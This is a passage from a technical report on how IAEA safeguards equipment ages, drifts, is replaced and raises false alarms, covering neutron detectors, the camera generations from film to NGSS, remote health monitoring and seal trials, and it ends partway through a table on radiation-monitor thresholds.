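A 7% shift would move the uranium-235 signal by about 13 keV. If the signal is 20 keV wide at half its height and the software counts everything within 20 keV of the expected energy, the shift would remove about 18% of the counts, ignoring background radiation. Uranium enriched to 5% would then appear to be about 4.1%. A shift in either direction loses counts, so such drift would tend to understate enrichment, the more dangerous error for safeguards.

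Radiation can cause much larger drift. Perrey, Ros and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the in-situ Performance of Neutron Detectors based on EJ-426 Scintillator*, tested neutron detectors in a storage pool at CLAB, Sweden's interim store for spent fuel. Two of the detectors had a scintillator, a material that flashes when radiation hits it, and a photomultiplier tube that turned the flashes into electrical pulses. The detectors spent eight months about 25 centimetres from a rack of 25 spent fuel assemblies, where the gamma dose rate was about 6 sieverts an hour, and received up to 35,000 grays. They kept working throughout, but the number of neutrons they identified fell to about 30% of the starting value.

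If the detectors lost a constant fraction of their remaining sensitivity each month, that fraction was about 14%. After three months, the count would have fallen by about 36% even with the fuel untouched. Radioactive decay would have reduced the neutron output of such old fuel by only about 1% in that time. Without a correction for drift, the reading would make it look as if a large part of the fuel was gone.

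Perrey and colleagues attributed the loss to materials that had become less transparent and to a fall in the tubes' gain after months of continuous high current. Other researchers had earlier exposed components to neutrons alone and found significant damage only above about 10^14 neutrons per cm². The CLAB detectors received around 5 × 10^9, about 20,000 times fewer, so the neutron tests gave no reason to expect damage. Gamma tests were a better guide. The tubes' manufacturer had reported that one type of window glass lost 30 to 60% of its transparency at 11,000 grays, while silica glass lost less than 5% at 390,000. But those tests covered only the glass, not the wear on the tubes from the high current produced by months in a strong gamma field.

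Age alone seems to matter much less. Swinhoe, Marlow and colleagues (2018), in *Long Term Performance Evaluation of Precision Data Technology (PDT) Amplifier Modules*, tested 42 helium-3 tubes, a common type of neutron detector, and their amplifiers, all of which had run continuously since 2009. No amplifier failed, and one had a low level of noise. They were preparing for a Japanese fuel plant whose monitoring system would have more than 800 tubes built into the shielding, where repairs would be difficult. With no failures in about 380 amplifier-years, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8% a year at 95% confidence, or six failures a year among 800 amplifiers. The equipment was measuring background radiation, so the result is weak evidence about how it would perform in hot or highly radioactive rooms.

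Detectors in other quiet settings were similarly stable. Helium-3 counters at an underground laboratory in Spain showed no significant change between October 2019 and March 2021, according to *Long-term evolution of the neutron rate at the Canfranc Underground Laboratory* (2022). An antineutrino detector at a reactor ran for two years on scintillator mixed several years earlier, with no visible ageing, according to *Experimental Results from an Antineutrino Detector for Cooperative Monitoring of Nuclear Reactors*.

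### Check sources and recalibration

Technicians detect drift by measuring something with a known value, usually a check source, which is a small radioactive sample they place in the same position each time. The network that monitors for nuclear tests uses caesium-137 to check its radioactive xenon detectors. Its software plots each result on a chart with a caution limit two standard deviations from the normal value and a warning limit at three, according to *Performance Monitoring of Beta-Gamma Detectors using Quality Control Data*.

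A longer check can reveal a smaller drift. Random variation in a count of 10,000 is about 1%, so a 2% drift would only just reach the caution limit. A count of a million reduces the variation to 0.1%. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a healthy detector that is checked daily will still cross the warning limit about once a year by chance.

The test sources also weaken over time. Caesium-137 loses about 2.3% of its activity a year, and californium-252, which Swinhoe and colleagues and the Spanish laboratory used to test neutron detectors, loses about 23%. Without a correction for this decay, a stable detector would seem to be failing. An abnormal result doesn't identify the cause, because either a misplaced source or a worn detector can change the count.

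A check shows that a detector's response has changed, and recalibration then sets a new conversion from counts to the quantity of interest. Operators of xenon detectors have often calibrated them only once or very rarely. *Radioxenon Efficiency Calibration Study of Beta-Gamma Detectors* (2025) describes nearly monthly calibrations of one system to find out whether such infrequent calibration is enough. Safeguards equipment is difficult to recalibrate because somebody has to bring the source. The antineutrino detector avoided this by using background gamma rays. In the pool at CLAB, Perrey and colleagues partly restored the lost sensitivity by raising the voltage on the tubes, although this cannot clear darkened glass.

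Periodic checks can miss a fault that comes and goes between them. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports that in a trial by Los Alamos National Laboratory and the enrichment company Urenco, an enrichment monitor was normally accurate to better than 1% of the measured value, but its readings sometimes jumped. A newer monitor, about half the size and weight of the current one, has so far run only in a laboratory at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Its developers told PNNL (2026) that they still need field data to show that it works properly once installed.

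## Obsolescence and the replacement of camera generations

The IAEA has to replace even working cameras once nobody makes the film, tape or circuit boards they need. It has changed its main type of surveillance camera three times since the 1970s, from film to video, then to the DCM-14 digital module, and then to the next generation surveillance system (NGSS).

| Generation | Entered use | Why the IAEA replaced it | Progress of the replacement |
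|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | About 1972 | Manufacturers stopped making film and cameras | Planned for 1989 to 1994, unfinished in 1997 |
| Video systems | 1976, main model from 1990 | Frequent failures, scarce spare parts | Decision in 1995, approval of digital cameras in 1998 |
| DCM-14 | 1998 | Obsolescence | Under way by 2014, almost complete in mid-2025 |
| NGSS | By 2014 | Still in use | Successor planned for after 2028 |

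### Film cameras

The IAEA explained in *Surveillance and Containment Measures to Support IAEA Safeguards* (1977) that commercial surveillance equipment often fell short of its requirements, so the agency built its own systems from ordinary commercial parts with a good record. The usual system had a Minolta camera, which used Super 8 home-movie film, inside a housing that revealed tampering. The first version weighed 18 kilograms. By 1977 the agency was testing a 2.6-kilogram version with an electronic timer that made the batteries last longer.

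*The modular integrated video system (MIVS)* (Gartner and Dawes, 1990) describes the 8-mm film camera system as cheap, easy to use and highly reliable after 18 years of improvements. A film held 7,200 pictures, enough for 25 days at one picture every five minutes, though the batteries sometimes ran out early in harsh conditions. But production of 8-mm film and cameras had almost stopped worldwide, while about 290 nuclear facilities had ageing film cameras that needed replacing.

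The agency planned to replace its film cameras between 1989 and 1994. But film cameras were still in use in 1997, according to *Testing New Surveillance Equipment for Safeguards Applications*, an IAEA symposium paper published that year by Fortakov, Gaertner and colleagues.

### Video recorders

The main replacement was the modular integrated video system (MIVS), which Sandia National Laboratories designed in the United States. Japan and West Germany each developed an alternative, but MIVS was ready first. It recorded on 8-mm video tape, another consumer format. One tape lasted 90 days when recording a picture every five minutes, and the camera worked in light 500 times dimmer than the film cameras needed.

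A MIVS unit cost about $13,000, compared with $2,300 for a pair of film cameras. One unit for each of the 290 facilities would have cost about $3.8 million, or more if some sites needed several units.

The IAEA tested ten units for five months in 1988. In tests that year, the agency and Sandia recorded more than three million pictures without losing surveillance. Gartner and Dawes give the system's reliability as over 98% for 26,000 pictures, or one 90-day period, at 90% confidence. That figure follows almost exactly from the tests, because three million pictures make about 115 batches of 26,000. If the chance of completing one batch were below 98%, the chance of completing 115 in a row would be below about 10% (0.98^115 ≈ 0.10).

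A 98% chance of surviving 90 days corresponds to an MTBF of about 147 months, so the 150-month target that the IAEA reported on in 2014 may date from this period.

However, the test ran much faster than real use. If all three million pictures came from the ten units, each unit took one about every 44 seconds instead of every five minutes, so the test covered 28 years of picture-taking in about four years of combined running time. It was a fair test of the recorders' moving parts, which wear with use, but a poor test of connectors, batteries and resistance to damp, which depend more on time. Counted in running time instead of pictures, ten units running for five months without failure would show only that the MTBF was above about 22 months, at the same confidence.

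Sandia ran 165 recorders for a total of ten million pictures to measure mechanical wear. Based on these and other results, and on cost, the IAEA decided to replace every MIVS recorder in the field after two years.

Fortakov and colleagues wrote that some authorised systems, particularly single-channel television systems, failed often enough to account for a significant share of all surveillance failures. They did not name the models, but MIVS was probably one of them because it had one camera per unit. They also wrote that the equipment's design was more than a decade old. It is unclear whether the systems had been unreliable from the start or had worn out.

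The earlier television systems had also disappointed. In 1977, about a year and a half after installing the first one, the IAEA called them very reliable and maintenance-free, but ten years later Heaysman and colleagues judged television worse than film. The early praise was based on very little evidence. Five systems running for a year without failure would show only that the mean time between failures was above about 26 months at 90% confidence.

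In October 1995 the IAEA finalized its policy of moving to digital cameras, less than six years after it had installed the first production MIVS. Spare parts for analogue equipment were already becoming scarce.

### The DCM-14

The agency tested three digital systems: Gemini from the US support programme, EMOSS-1 from the French company Hymatom, and VDIS from the German support programme. It wanted at least 150 months of combined running time for each, at sites like those where it would use them. By the end of April 1997, EMOSS had accumulated 78 months, Gemini 32 and VDIS 27. The agency also agreed on a single definition of failure and separated equipment faults from failures with other causes.

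Reaching that goal was still weak evidence of reliability. The DCM-14, the module from the German programme, went into service in 1998 before anyone had detected its vulnerability to neutrons.

From 1999 to 2001, the agency spent an average of roughly $37,000 on digital surveillance for each of its first 200 or so units, including any servers and spares. This was nearly three times the price of a MIVS, not adjusted for inflation.

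In its implementation report for 2014, the IAEA listed the continuing replacement of "obsolete surveillance equipment" with the NGSS among the year's main developments. It had installed more than half (at least 184) of its 367 new cameras in the previous twelve months. At that pace, it would have replaced the 987 older ones by the middle of 2020.

The IAEA reported in August 2025 that it had "almost completed" the change to cameras based on the DCM-C5 and DCM-A1, the core modules of the NGSS. The change therefore averaged at most 94 cameras a year after 2014, about half the 2014 pace.

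The pandemic probably explains part of the delay, since quarantine rules in many countries kept technicians from travelling. The agency also described the work as replacing systems reaching the end of their life, which suggests that it left many older cameras in place until they were due for replacement. This spreads the cost and avoids throwing away working equipment, but the agency has to keep spares, software and trained staff for two generations at once.

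### Early problems with the NGSS

The NGSS has also had a radiation problem, because its cameras store pictures on SD cards that turned out to need protection from neutrons. Work under the US support programme produced a small neutron shield for the cards. According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, its plan for development work that needs outside support, member states were to supply about 250 shields in early 2022, enough for about one camera in six. This was at least seven years after the agency began installing the system. The IAEA did not say whether cards had failed in nuclear plants or only in tests.

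Germany also pays for firmware updates to correct faults that appear in acceptance tests and in the field. Neither measure suggests a problem as serious as the one with the DCM-14. The IAEA's camera systems as a group beat the 150-month target in 2014, and by the end of that year more than a quarter of the cameras were new. The NGSS is therefore unlikely to have had a disastrous start, but it may have had a somewhat poor one, because most of the new cameras had run for only part of the year.

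It is also unfair at first to compare a new camera generation with the one it replaces. By the time MIVS arrived, the IAEA had spent 18 years improving its film cameras, spare parts and procedures. Inspectors had to learn the new system while its faults were still being discovered.

### Why approved equipment ages quickly

In the early 1980s the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined why equipment was slow to reach IAEA inspectors. For GAO's *New And Better Equipment Being Made Available For International Nuclear Safeguards* (1984), IAEA officials estimated that a new instrument took 30 months to reach routine use, with a range of 16 to 57. The work had five steps:

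- defining the need
- writing the specifications
- building a prototype
- testing a field version
- preparing instructions and getting states to accept the instrument

Testing could take the longest, up to 18 months. MIVS later took 52 months to go from the IAEA's request in October 1985 to the first production unit in a plant in February 1990.

Plant operators caused some of the delay. They wanted the IAEA to use proven instruments but did not want it to test them in their own plants, partly because a faulty device might raise a false alarm, which would embarrass them politically and take time to resolve. Manuals were often inadequate, a serious problem for an agency with high staff turnover and inspectors whose English varied. Developers also consulted inspectors too little, and some instruments had keys too close together for someone wearing protective gloves.

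The IAEA's budget rules made buying equipment harder. Until 1983, the agency lost any equipment money it had not spent by 31 December. After 1983, it could commit money in one year and spend it in the next.

Of the 21 types of equipment that the United States had developed for the IAEA, 15 were in use or available, two were still in testing, and four were neither in use nor likely to be. GAO had no authority to audit the IAEA, so it relied heavily on what officials told it. Its evidence covered portable measuring instruments as well as cameras.

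A delay of two or three years matters more for electronics than for a steel container, because designers choose components early and manufacturers may stop making them before the replacement campaign ends. A camera the IAEA installed in 2025 belongs to a generation it was already installing in 2014.

Small production runs make obsolescence worse. The first MIVS order was for 50 units, and the IAEA's whole fleet today is about 1,400 cameras, so a manufacturer has little reason to keep a production line open. The agency has therefore built its systems around consumer products such as home-movie film, video tape and memory cards, which are cheap and well tested but go out of production when consumers stop buying them. Products still on sale can also run short. In 2022 the IAEA was increasing its stocks of lithium-ion batteries and solid-state storage because of supply problems during the pandemic.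 Stockpiling works for a while, but batteries deteriorate in storage.

Security review takes more time because any change to a device that protects evidence may give someone a new way to tamper with it. For example, the NGSS can check the cable to an analogue camera by sending a signal along it and analysing the reflections, which change if someone interferes with the cable. Specialists finished assessing this feature for vulnerabilities in 2020, but in 2022 the IAEA did not expect inspectors to be able to review the data routinely until mid-2023. Similarly, the IAEA completed the core of its new software for reviewing pictures in May 2021 and approved it for use at headquarters. But the portable computers that inspectors take to plants needed further tests, which it expected to finish in the third quarter of 2022.

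The IAEA also depends on member states for much of its development work. It had no dedicated research and development budget and relied on 21 national and regional support programmes, according to its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020). These programmes provide expertise the agency could not afford, but they have been better at creating equipment than at keeping it running.

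Users, developers and funders of software for safeguards instruments met in Vienna in 2014 to discuss why it was so hard to maintain. *The U.S./IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation* (Pepper, Pickett and colleagues, 2015) reports that support programmes sometimes considered their work finished once they had delivered a program. National laboratories maintained their software only if a sponsor paid. Companies often kept the source code secret, so the IAEA could not fix even simple faults itself. Some programs depended on a single developer, who might change jobs, fall ill or die. The IAEA had no inventory of its software, and the participants urged it to make one.

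They also recommended that every support programme agree with the IAEA, before development starts, on who will maintain the software. Germany's support for the NGSS follows this approach at least in part. It covers fault corrections, changes that inspectors request, and updates to keep the cameras compatible with the agency's system of cryptographic keys.

Instruments that run commercial operating systems also face a deadline the IAEA does not control, the end of vendor support. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and ended general support for it in April 2014. If developers choose a new operating system, take four years to get an instrument approved, and the IAEA then installs it over five years, with each unit serving for ten, the last unit would retire 19 years after the choice. If the system were supported for as long as Windows XP, that would be about six years after support ended.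 The instrument would keep working, but nobody would routinely fix newly discovered security flaws. Upgrading the operating system would require new tests and probably another security review.

### Replacing the NGSS

The IAEA intended to introduce a successor to the NGSS after 2028. In 2022 it was drawing up the requirements and planned to hold a workshop on them late that year. One option was a camera that measures distance with laser light as well as taking pictures. Such a camera does not need the lights to be on, and its data would be harder to fake than a flat picture. Developers of self-driving cars had already made the technology much more practical for the agency.

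In January 2026 the IAEA still described the successor only in general terms. It listed new capabilities for the cameras in "future surveillance systems" among its 17 top needs for outside support, but gave no date.

If the IAEA made a formal request in 2026 and development took as long as it did for MIVS, the first new cameras would reach plants in 2030. NGSS cameras from 2014 would then be about 16 years old, although the agency generally wants equipment to last up to ten years. If the replacement campaign also took as long as the present one, some NGSS cameras would stay in use into the 2040s.

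Replacing 1,400 cameras would cost about $18 million at the 1990 price of a MIVS, or about $52 million at the approximate price of the first digital units. Inflation would raise both figures considerably, while cheaper electronics might lower them.

The IAEA may have to pay for new cameras when it is short of money. The unfunded part of its safeguards programme rose from €45.7 million in 2018–2019 to €69.1 million in 2022–2023. In 2025 it forecast that, from the late 2020s, replacing its existing safeguards assets would cost more than it had historically received for the purpose.

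## Remote health checks and maintenance records

The IAEA keeps cameras in service for ten years or more, so it has to find and repair faults during that time. Where a plant has a data link, staff in Vienna can check for faults using the state-of-health data that devices send about their power, storage, temperature and tamper sensors.

### What a device sends

In 2002 a DCM-14 camera could read nearby electronic seals and embed their data in its pictures, so one link carried both. But a camera fault would also stop the seal data from reaching Vienna, although each seal keeps its own log.

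The fullest public discussion of health data comes from a workshop that Brookhaven National Laboratory hosted in October 2002. IAEA staff wanted to check from Vienna or a field office that every system was working, and to review critical indicators daily and others weekly. But each developer reported faults in its own way, and the logs were very long. One site had 18 cameras, seven server-based surveillance units and four radiation monitors. If each of these 29 devices sent one message an hour, someone would have to read almost 700 messages a day from that site alone. The agency wanted software to go through the logs overnight.

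In 2014 the IAEA introduced a common remote-monitoring interface in several types of equipment, which should make it easier to process messages from different manufacturers' devices. The agency does not appear to publish its current schedule for reviewing health data.

Remote reporting can decide which device looks best for a job. Gonçalves, Funk and Richter, in *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance*, describe how European safeguards experts scored three seals for the lid of a spent fuel cask. On the seven requirements listed, an electronic seal scored 4.5, a metal cap −1 and a simpler fibre-optic seal −1.5. The electronic seal led because it offered remote reading, a time stamp and health data. Without those three requirements, the metal cap would have won with 2 points, against 1.5 for each of the others, because only it could work in a strong radiation field. The experts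 weighted every requirement equally and acknowledged that they had not solved the problem of comparing such different factors.

### Authentication and silence

A false health report could hide a fault, so in 2002 the IAEA required devices to authenticate their data inside a sealed, tamper-revealing enclosure before sending them out. The device signs each message with a private key, and a computer in Vienna checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone alters the message in transit, the check fails. The agency preferred this method to signing and checking with the same secret key, because with a shared key every computer that checks messages could also forge them. However, public-key signatures need more computing power, which is a problem for a seal running on a small battery.

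Encryption mainly serves the host state, which does not want outsiders to read data about its plants. It also helps the IAEA by keeping a state that is planning a diversion from learning which camera is broken. Participants at the Brookhaven workshop discussed how to keep a device's condition secret, and one suggestion was to transmit at random times so that nobody could tell from the traffic when something had triggered a device.

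When a device stops transmitting, the IAEA has no signature to check. It does not appear to have published what its staff do next. They would presumably look at the last health data, check whether other devices at the site were still transmitting, and ask the operator about power cuts. If a remote restart failed, they would have to send someone. Until that person arrived, they might not know whether a camera had stopped recording or was still storing pictures it could not send.

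### What early detection saves

The IAEA says its inspectors visited one plant every three months before it received the plant's data remotely. If inspectors visit every 90 days, have no health data between visits, and can replace a failed camera on the spot, the camera is out of service for 45 days on average and 90 at worst. This assumes a failure is equally likely on any day.

With a daily health report, staff in Vienna learn of the failure within about a day. The loss then depends on how quickly they can get a technician to the plant. Let R be the number of days from failure to repair, and T the number of days between routine visits. The chance that a routine visit comes before the technician is R/T, and when it does, it shortens the outage by R/2 on average. The average loss is therefore

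R − R² / (2T)

provided R is no longer than T. The last column of the table applies this to 63 failures a year, the upper estimate for the IAEA's camera systems in 2014.

| Days from failure to repair | Average days lost per failure | Days lost a year with 63 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 190 |
| 10 | 9 | 600 |
| 30 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 45 | 2,800 |

A technician who arrives after ten days prevents about four-fifths of the loss, but a visit after 90 days prevents none of it, no matter how quickly IAEA staff in Vienna noticed the fault.

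Health data save less recording time where inspectors visit often. Plutonium stores used to need monthly inspections, because the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium within a month. With monthly visits, using health data to detect a fault and repair it within ten days cuts the average loss from 15 days to about eight. The main benefit of a remote link at such a store is fewer trips. *Use of Electronic Seals and Remote Data Transmission to Increase the Efficiency* (2014) describes using a link for this purpose at a plutonium store in Sellafield, England. But fewer visits also make the IAEA more dependent on the link. If inspectors came once a year, a fault that the health data missed would last six months on average.

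Quick repair also makes backup devices more effective. If two cameras cover the same area and technicians visit every three months, each camera needs an MTBF of about 20 months for the pair to reach 150 months. If failed cameras are repaired after ten days, each needs an MTBF of only about ten months. However, a hundred pairs of these less reliable cameras would have about 240 camera failures a year instead of 113, and the agency would need enough technicians to repair each one within ten days.

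Getting data early can matter even when no equipment has failed. At the Brookhaven workshop, Gonçalves described a station that measured finished fuel elements and stored the results for inspectors, who might come only every 100 days. By then, an element that an inspector wanted to re-check might already be in a reactor.

### Maintenance missions

The IAEA's implementation report for 2014 gives figures for its technicians' work in two successive years.

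| | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Missions to install, replace or maintain cameras | 47 | 35 |
| Days in the field for those missions | 425 | 361 |
| Maintenance visits to unattended monitors | 31 | 22 |
| Days in the field for unattended monitors | 491 | 473 |
| Systems read remotely | 279 | 285 |
| Facilities with those systems | 123 | 127 |
| Electronic seals read remotely | 206 | 207 |

In 2014 the IAEA had cameras in 35 states and sent 35 camera missions. It had unattended monitors in 22 states and made 22 maintenance visits. That averages one visit per state for each type of equipment, although states with many plants probably had several visits and others none.

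The camera missions also had to install new equipment, including replacements for more than 200 old cameras and systems, so few of the missions can have been urgent repairs. If the camera systems had anywhere near 63 failures that year, the IAEA did not send a separate mission for each one. Teams may have repaired several systems on one trip, and inspectors or national authorities may have replaced some parts themselves. Other repairs probably had to wait, so a ten-day repair time looks optimistic for many sites.

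Unattended monitors took about three days of field work per installed system, compared with less than half a day per camera system. The 12 major monitor upgrades that the IAEA completed that year may explain part of the difference. Camera missions fell by a quarter from 2013 to 2014 while the number of cameras rose slightly, which is consistent with better reliability. But the average mission also lengthened from nine days to just over ten, so the agency may just have combined trips.

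In 2014, 127 facilities in 23 states had remote reading. Cameras were running at 263 facilities, so at least 136 of those did not have it.

The IAEA reported 1,133 days of field work on all its equipment in 2019, up from about 1,004 in 2018, not counting travel and rest days. At the end of 2019 it was collecting 1,708 data streams from 140 facilities in 30 states. Of these streams, 775 came from surveillance systems, 374 from unattended monitors and 559 from electronic seals. One system can produce several streams, so the total is not directly comparable with the 285 systems of 2014. The number of facilities is a better measure of growth, and it rose by only 13 from 2014. In 2019 at least 121 of the 261 facilities with cameras still had no remote link.

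The monthly volume of data sent over the links almost tripled between 2015 and 2019, and the IAEA needed extra resources to keep the infrastructure available and secure. In the year to June 2025, the agency also used the links to check its inventory of installed equipment, which saves inspectors from doing so on site.

### Power cuts and full storage

*Ahaus Field Test Remote Data Transmission Phase II* (1998) covers a trial named after a German town with a spent fuel store. According to the paper, the most important requirement for remote monitoring is that authentic data reach headquarters without loss. To meet it, equipment has to survive power cuts and keep its data while the link is down.

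Battery backup dates back to at least 1985, when Sandia National Laboratories developed a monitoring system that included an uninterruptible power supply. The IAEA's draft guidelines of 2002 called for batteries that would last at least three hours under reduced operation, so that computers and instruments could shut down without damaging their files. The agency wanted the shutdown to begin as soon as the plant lost power, not when the batteries were nearly empty. A watchdog timer would restart the computer afterwards. Shutting down early protects the stored data, but recording stops sooner unless the cameras have their own batteries.

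Three hours of backup power is enough for a brief fault in a plant's supply but not for a day-long blackout. Devices that use little power can last much longer. One small recorder that developers were testing in 2002 was meant to serve two cameras for three months on two AA batteries.

The guidelines also required storage for 100 days, ten more than a three-month gap between visits. At one picture every five minutes, that is 28,800 pictures. At one picture a minute, the same storage would fill in 20 days. If the link broke at a site with yearly visits, someone would have to repair it or collect the data within 100 days. In 2002 the agency was looking for removable storage that could hold up to a year of data.

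Storing copies of the data in several places protects against a failed recorder, as duplicate recorders did in the television systems of the 1980s. In 2002 the workshop discussed giving each instrument its own memory so that inspectors could recover the data if the central computer failed. By 2019 the IAEA was collecting data directly from cameras and sensors where possible, and said this made collection more reliable.

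Clocks can also be wrong after a long outage. A clock that gains two seconds a day is three minutes fast after 90 days. If a camera takes a picture every minute, inspectors could then match a radiation peak to the wrong picture and find nothing in it to explain the peak.

### Limits of remote care

The IAEA needs a state's agreement before it installs its own surveillance equipment. For Germany, according to *Containment and Surveillance*, the details belong in the Subsidiary Arrangements, which set out how the safeguards agreement works in practice. At the end of 2014 the agency was still discussing remote monitoring with several states. A state can also withdraw its cooperation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Reports Point to Reinstallation of IAEA Surveillance Cameras in Iranian Nuclear Sites* recounts that, after Iran had removed cameras in stages, the head of the IAEA spoke in 2023 of reconnecting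 some online monitoring systems, while Tehran denied any agreement on new cameras.

A state willing to allow remote monitoring may still have poor connections. In 2002 only 40 of the IAEA's 57 digital surveillance systems capable of remote monitoring were transmitting over a link. Telephone lines were unreliable in some countries, and digital lines were incompatible in others. Since 2022 the war in Ukraine has also interrupted data links.

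The IAEA can use software to restart a computer from Vienna, but someone has to visit the site, usually with an escort from the plant, to fix a dead battery or a broken lens. The agency therefore tries to find faults before installation. It typically runs an unattended system for 90 days at headquarters and installs it only if it runs without failure, according to *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues. This test removes units with early defects, but a system with a mean time between failures of only 30 months would still pass nine times out of ten.

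Remote access is also a security risk, because an intruder could misuse a connection that lets technicians restart a device or change its settings. In 2002 the agency wanted only its technical division to have access to the settings of its data-collection computers. Haddal and colleagues list falsifying health data as a possible aim of an attack on safeguards equipment. A device that can send data but not receive commands is safer, but then technicians must travel to the plant even for a fault that a restart would clear.

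## False alarms from seals, detectors and image review

A knocked cable can make an intact seal record an opening, a uranium cylinder on its way to a declared destination can trigger a radiation monitor, and a shadow can make review software flag images of an empty room. IAEA staff then have to work out what happened. Engineers who ran field trials of this equipment usually described the false alarms and the settings they changed, but seldom counted the alarms, so outsiders mostly have to estimate false alarm rates.

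### How a seal logs a false opening

In 2006, the IAEA began replacing an older electronic seal, VACOSS, with its present one, the electronic optical sealing system (EOSS). EOSS logs an opening when a pulse of light fails to return through its fibre loop. According to *Containment and Surveillance*, it also checks for light that arrives while its own laser is off, which could mean an intruder is feeding light into the fibre.

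A pulse can go missing for innocent reasons, such as a bent fibre, dirt in a connector or a trolley that catches the cable. EOSS uses fibre with a very thin core, which makes a bypass harder to build but probably also makes the seal more sensitive to dirt and loose connectors.

Suppose a seal sends one pulse a second, or about 32 million a year. If it loses one in ten million by chance, it will log about three false openings a year. Logging an opening only after two missed pulses in a row would almost eliminate these. It would not prevent false openings caused by a loose connector, which blocks many consecutive pulses, and it would give an intruder an extra second.

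Extreme cold can cause a false alarm. Some memory chips keep their contents without power if they are cold enough, so a thief could in theory freeze a seal, disconnect its battery and read out its cryptographic keys. EOSS seals therefore erase their keys at very low temperatures. A seal that got that cold by accident could no longer authenticate its data, and staff in Vienna could easily mistake it for one under attack. Schoeneman, in *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies*, describes a similar choice for a family of American sensors whose users select which events destroy the keys. If they choose poorly, a sensor may destroy its keys too early or not at all.

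Camera housings can also cause false alarms. The DCM-14 cameras sent the state of a housing switch with each picture file. A technician who opens the housing for a repair trips the switch just as an intruder would, and a worn switch might open briefly under vibration.

The IAEA's standard qualification tests can show that a seal survives a given shock, but they are too short to show how many false openings it would log in five years on a cask. Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004) discuss these tests in connection with EOSS.

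### What the seal trials found

From October 1996 to May 1997, the IAEA and the US Department of Energy tested remote monitoring in a vault of highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *Technical Results of Y-12/IAEA Field Trial of Remote Monitoring System* (Corbell, Whitaker and colleagues, 1997) describes two trays of containers fitted with VACOSS seals, a second type of fibre seal, motion sensors and radiation sensors. During the monthly inspections, staff removed and replaced containers so the engineers could compare the alarms with known events.

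Both kinds of seal performed as expected, although the engineers wanted mechanical changes to each before routine use. They changed the motion sensor to report the end of a movement only after the tray had been still for more than 60 seconds, which merges the stops and starts of one handling operation into a single event. This has little effect on security because the sensor still reports the start of the movement.

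On two days of the trial, the review computers did not authenticate the data. That is less than 1% of about 240 days, but in real use each such day would need an explanation, because forged data would also fail authentication. Corbell and colleagues do not say how many false alarms the seals gave. Even a count of zero would have been weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the trial covered only two trays.

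*Report on Radio Frequency Identification 2010 Category I Vault Testing Program* (Koenig, Willoner and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial of 20 radio tags in a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The tags belonged to a US Department of Energy system, not to the IAEA. Each had a sensor under the bolts of a drum lid that gave an alarm if the bolts loosened. Engineers replaced some sensors that gave false alarms early in the trial, and the team noted no unusual alarms after that.

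The paper covers only the first two months of a six-month programme. If all 20 tags had run for two months without a false alarm, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.9 per tag per year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a store with 250 such tags might have 225 false alarms a year. Sixteen of the 20 tags also hung on stands instead of drums, so nobody handled them in the usual way.

Lost radio messages were more noticeable. The tags usually replied within two requests, but on one occasion, at 30°C and 60% humidity, the engineers needed five requests to get replies from all 20. The cause is unclear. Lost messages matter because a missing reply can also mean that someone has removed or destroyed a seal.

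At the same site, the IAEA uses battery-powered radio seals of a different design, in its Remotely Monitored Sealing Array. These seals send an alert at once if their fibre breaks and report their own condition, typically twice a day. *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact* (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020) reports that the store had more than 250 of these seals, and that staff replaced 73 between March 2019 and February 2020 because of failures or low batteries.

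Replacements in a year came to almost 30% of the number of seals, or one per seal about every 41 months. This is not a false-alarm rate, and it can't be compared with the IAEA's old target of 150 months between failures, because a flat battery is often just the end of a normal life. But replacing a seal means detaching it, so staff have to match every replacement to the record to tell it apart from a break-in. Most replacements also meant moving one to seven stacks of containers, which exposed workers to radiation.

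Staff must also decide how many missing health reports should prompt them to act. If 250 seals each report to Vienna twice a day and the radio link loses 2% of the reports at random, an average of ten out of 500 will be missing each day. If staff wait until three reports in a row are missing from the same seal, they would have a false alarm only about once every 250 days, but a dead seal could go unnoticed for up to a day and a half. Real losses come in clusters, as the hot day in the Savannah River trial suggests, so false alarms would be more frequent than that.

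Hasty and colleagues proposed sealing only the outer rows of the store, since nobody could reach the inner containers without moving the outer ones. This would remove about 66 seals, which would reduce false alarms and, at the same replacement rate, avoid about 19 replacements a year. However, each remaining seal would protect more material, so a seal failure would leave more material unsealed.

Actual counts of false alarms have to come from outside the nuclear field. In US government tests of a sensor that detects break-ins to shipping containers, three containers in 1,000 gave nuisance alarms, against a permitted 1%, according to FreightWaves' *Smart box tests show low false alarm rates; other problems crop up*. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory ran the tests, but the figure came from a manager at the manufacturer. With a sample of that size, the true rate was very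 probably below 0.9%. But a container's journey usually lasts weeks, while an IAEA seal may stay in place for years. If 0.3% of seals gave a false alarm each month, 250 seals would give nine false alarms a year.

### Radiation monitors

A radiation monitor that triggers an alarm or a camera compares the current count with the normal background. The count varies by chance even when nothing moves, so the trigger threshold has to be higher than the background by some margin.

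Curtis and Myjak (2016), in *A Radiation-Triggered Surveillance System for UF6 Cylinder Monitoring*, worked out how this might operate at an enrichment plant, where uranium arrives and leaves in large cylinders. Their monitor would measure the average count rate and trigger a camera whenever the rate went more than three standard deviations above or below it. For their simulation, they used five standard deviations. The difference is large. Assume a background of 900 counts a second and one reading a second, so that the standard deviation is 30 counts:

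| Threshold | False triggers from chance alone | Smallest rise caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | About 230 a day | 16% |
| 4 standard deviations | 5 or 6 a day | 19% |
| 5 standard deviations | One every two to three weeks | 23% |

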